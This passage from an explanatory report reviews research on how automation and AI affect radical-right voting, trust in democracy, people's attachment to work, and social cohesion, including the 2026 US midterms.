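Stanig and his colleagues don't present robots as the main cause of the radical right's growth. He told PsyPost that they suspect the decline of trade unions helps explain why economic distress has benefited the right. Scheiring, Serrano-Alarcón and colleagues (2024) combined studies of economic insecurity and populism and found that insecurity typically explained about a third of recent surges in populist support. Automation is only one source of insecurity, so its share is presumably smaller. Scheiring and colleagues also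 found signs that journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, but the link between insecurity and populism remained after they corrected for this.

Research on people who lose from technology also neglects the many skilled workers who gain modestly from digital technology, as Gallego, Kurer and Schöll point out in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*. Because these workers vote too, an effect found among losers can't simply be extended to the whole electorate.

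Colantone told Bocconi University that people who lose from trade and people who lose from automation tend to vote alike, but he sees some reason for optimism because the firms adopting robots are successful and could in principle fund redistribution. Whether redistribution would win voters back depends on what they are upset about.

### Losing status while keeping a job

Several studies suggest that fear of decline drives votes for the radical right more than poverty does. *The 'Losers of Automation'* (2019), by Zhen Jie Im and three co-authors, combined a large European survey with estimates of each worker's automation risk. In an article for the LSE, Kurer and Bruno Palier report that the people most likely to vote for the radical right had jobs at high risk of automation and incomes that just lasted, or didn't quite last, until the end of the month. According to IFOW, voters in actual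 hardship were more likely to lose interest in politics.

The risk estimates came from Arntz and colleagues, so they share that study's weaknesses. They also don't measure what workers expected, so a clerk with a high risk score may never have worried about automation.

Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, followed the same routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, over several years in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Routine workers make up 25% to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Their occupations are shrinking mainly because fewer people enter them and more leave. Many workers keep their jobs until they retire, but their pay and prospects fall behind other people's.

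Kurer distinguished routine workers who stayed in routine work from those who left by different routes, including unemployment. Concern about one's place in the social order, rather than unemployment or acute hardship, raised support for right-wing populist parties. People who lost a job were more likely to respond with economic demands. His method adjusts for differences between people who leave routine work and those who stay, but only if the surveys recorded them.

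This pattern resembles the reduced hiring of beginners that payroll studies have found in occupations exposed to AI. If Kurer is right, an occupation that shrinks this way could produce political discontent even without a rise in layoffs or unemployment. That discontent would not necessarily benefit the radical right, because the routine workers he studied were mostly lower middle class, whereas AI can do much of the work of graduates, who tend to vote differently.

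Kurer also suggests, as one possible interpretation, that ordinary welfare policy might do little to reduce support for these parties, because a benefit payment doesn't restore someone's standing. His results show who supports populists but not how those people would vote if governments spent more.

### When people read that AI will replace workers

The robot studies measure exposure, so they can't show the effects of believing in job losses. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) examines that belief, starting with survey data from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. This view was especially common in richer countries, according to *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a statement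 from LMU, Granulo's university in Munich.

People who expected AI to replace workers were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, for example in discussions about how to govern it. The link held when the researchers adjusted for politics, background and attitudes to technology. But this is a correlation, and the distrust may have come first, since someone who already distrusts politicians has a reason to expect them to let companies replace workers.

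In two experiments, 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States read about a future in which AI either replaces human labour or creates new jobs. In both countries, those who read about replacement reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with AI's development. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

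This is the best evidence that believing in job losses can affect trust even when nobody loses a job, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. With about 600 people in each group, a difference of roughly 0.11 standard deviations would be statistically significant. If trust follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would reduce the share of people above the original average from 50% to about 46%.

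The experiments also compared a hopeful scenario with a gloomy one, so part of the difference in trust could have arisen because the hopeful scenario raised it, not because the gloomy one lowered it. Participants responded to a single text about an imagined future. In the experiment with a fictional politician's statements, the effects on demand for government action were no longer detectable two months later. People outside an experiment hear about AI and jobs repeatedly, which might strengthen the effect or make them used to the message.

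In that other experiment, a pessimistic statement made people want more political intervention, which seems at first to contradict this experiment. A likely reason is that the politician promised to protect workers. Without such a promise, a future in which AI replaces people offers voters nothing to support and may lead them to think that politics can't change it. According to LMU, Granulo similarly thinks it could help to tell people that AI's future is not fixed and that democratic choices can shape it.

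### What a guaranteed income would not replace

If work gives people more than money, losing it could cause resentment that benefits don't remove. *What is Work For?*, by Julian Jacobs of Oxford University and Google DeepMind, asked 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India why they value their jobs. Of these, 7,106 were working. Google DeepMind supported the survey in June and July 2026. As an AI developer, it has an interest in how the public sees AI, but the paper concludes that income payments may not be enough, which is an inconvenient finding for an AI company.

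Jacobs sorted workers by what they rated most important. Purpose, learning or contributing to society came first for 33%, pay and benefits for 26%, the company of other people for 23%, and status for 17%. These shares depend partly on how he resolved ties, which affected about a third of the people he classified. For instance, he counted anyone who gave the top rating to both pay and purpose as motivated by purpose, so the true share who work mainly for money may well be higher than 26%.

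His model gives the income someone would need in order to give up a job willingly:

income needed = pay + (non-monetary value of the job − non-monetary value of life without it)

Both values in the brackets are measured in money. Suppose a nurse earns £30,000 a year and values the purpose and company she finds at work at £6,000 a year more than what she would find outside it. She would need £36,000 a year to feel no worse off without the job, so a benefit that replaced her full pay would leave her £6,000 short. Someone who dislikes his job might accept less than his pay.

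The answers suggest that most people are less attached to their jobs than the nurse is. About three-quarters of workers said they would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay. A fifth refused even 120% of it, with a higher share refusing among those motivated by purpose (23%) than among those motivated by pay (14%). On average, workers motivated by purpose wanted only about two to six percentage points more of their salary than those motivated by pay, depending on how Jacobs treated the people who refused every offer.

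These offers were hypothetical and involved leaving a job by choice. A man who accepts a good offer can tell his friends that he retired early, but a man replaced by software might feel humiliated even if he received the same income. The survey can't measure that difference, which matters most for Kurer's argument about status.

### Expected harm and a "rigged" system

In the British part of the survey, Jacobs asked whether the economic and political system is "rigged to serve the rich and powerful". Among the roughly 1,500 workers he analysed, those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry agreed more strongly. A one standard deviation increase in expected harm was associated with a 0.15 to 0.30 standard deviation increase in agreement, depending on what people valued about work. For comparison, workers from high-income households agreed about 0.3 standard deviations less than those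 from low-income households.

White-collar workers were more likely to expect AI to replace their own job, but this expectation had no measurable link with seeing the system as rigged. One reason may be that not everyone who expects to be replaced fears it. Among people who thought AI would replace their job, about half of those motivated by purpose, company or status expected AI to increase the amount of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those motivated by pay. A programmer, for example, may expect to stop writing code and do something better paid. Polls that measure only whether people expect AI to replace their job can therefore overstate how many feel threatened.

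Jacobs had predicted that people who value work for more than money would react more strongly to expected harm. But the link between expected harm and answers to the "rigged" question was about equally strong for them and for workers motivated by pay. They did react more strongly when asked whether AI would be good or bad for national politics. However, that question closely resembles the ones about AI's effect on their industry, and a person who dislikes AI would probably answer all of them negatively.

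Across the four countries, purpose-driven workers who expected more harm from AI were somewhat less likely to intend to vote for right-wing populist parties, and the other groups showed no clear increase. In Britain, workers motivated by purpose or pay were more likely to support redistribution if they expected harm. Fear of AI may therefore push voters in a different political direction than exposure to robots does, but these are correlations from a single survey. For example, people who already think the system is rigged may expect employers to use AI against them.

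### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

AI was a newly prominent issue in the US midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. But in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the news site Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

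That judgement is plausible. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so AI isn't needed to explain the result. Voters who were angry about AI also had no obvious party to punish. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to make protecting workers from AI a high priority. Even an issue that matters a great deal to voters may not change which party they vote for if both parties take the popular side.

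Researchers could test this by repeating the 2016 county comparison with exposure to AI instead of robots. The results would be harder to interpret because jobs exposed to AI are common in cities with many graduates, which already leaned Democratic. A simple comparison would mostly reflect those older political differences. Researchers would need to compare how much the vote changed in similar cities with different mixes of office work.

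AI could also affect democracy in ways that don't depend on voters' fears. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the enormous investment in computing has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek influence over their regulators. Transformer reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms while groups favouring stricter safety rules did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

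### Trust between people

Much less is known about social cohesion outside politics. The studies of robots and AI described here measured votes, satisfaction with democracy and willingness to take part in politics, not whether neighbours or colleagues trust one another less after machines take over work. To find out, researchers would need to survey the same people about their trust in others over several years and compare those whose work changed with those whose work did not.

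Work is one of the places where people meet, so Jacobs' survey gives indirect evidence about how job loss might affect social cohesion. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for company were only slightly more likely than those motivated by pay to refuse every offer to quit (17% against 14%). If they lost their job but received an income, 51% said they would volunteer or care for family, and 46% said they would look for paid work or start a business. Many people therefore expect to find company elsewhere. Such plans may be too hopeful, and they depend on the income arriving. Evidence that people in hardship lose interest in politics suggests that some would withdraw instead.

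The clearest example of machines causing open conflict comes from Britain's Industrial Revolution. Workers rioted against machinery in Lancashire in 1779, and textile workers known as Luddites destroyed machines between 1811 and 1813. Frey and colleagues cite estimates that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 14%. Power looms reduced hand-loom weavers' earnings to bare subsistence.

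Most of those workers could not vote, so they had few peaceful ways to resist. Workers today can vote, and generative AI has so far had little measurable effect on their pay. The British case is therefore weak evidence that AI will lead to riots. Only 22% of the British public expect it to lead to riots in any form. But the case shows that a country can become much richer over decades while many of its workers have good reason to be angry.
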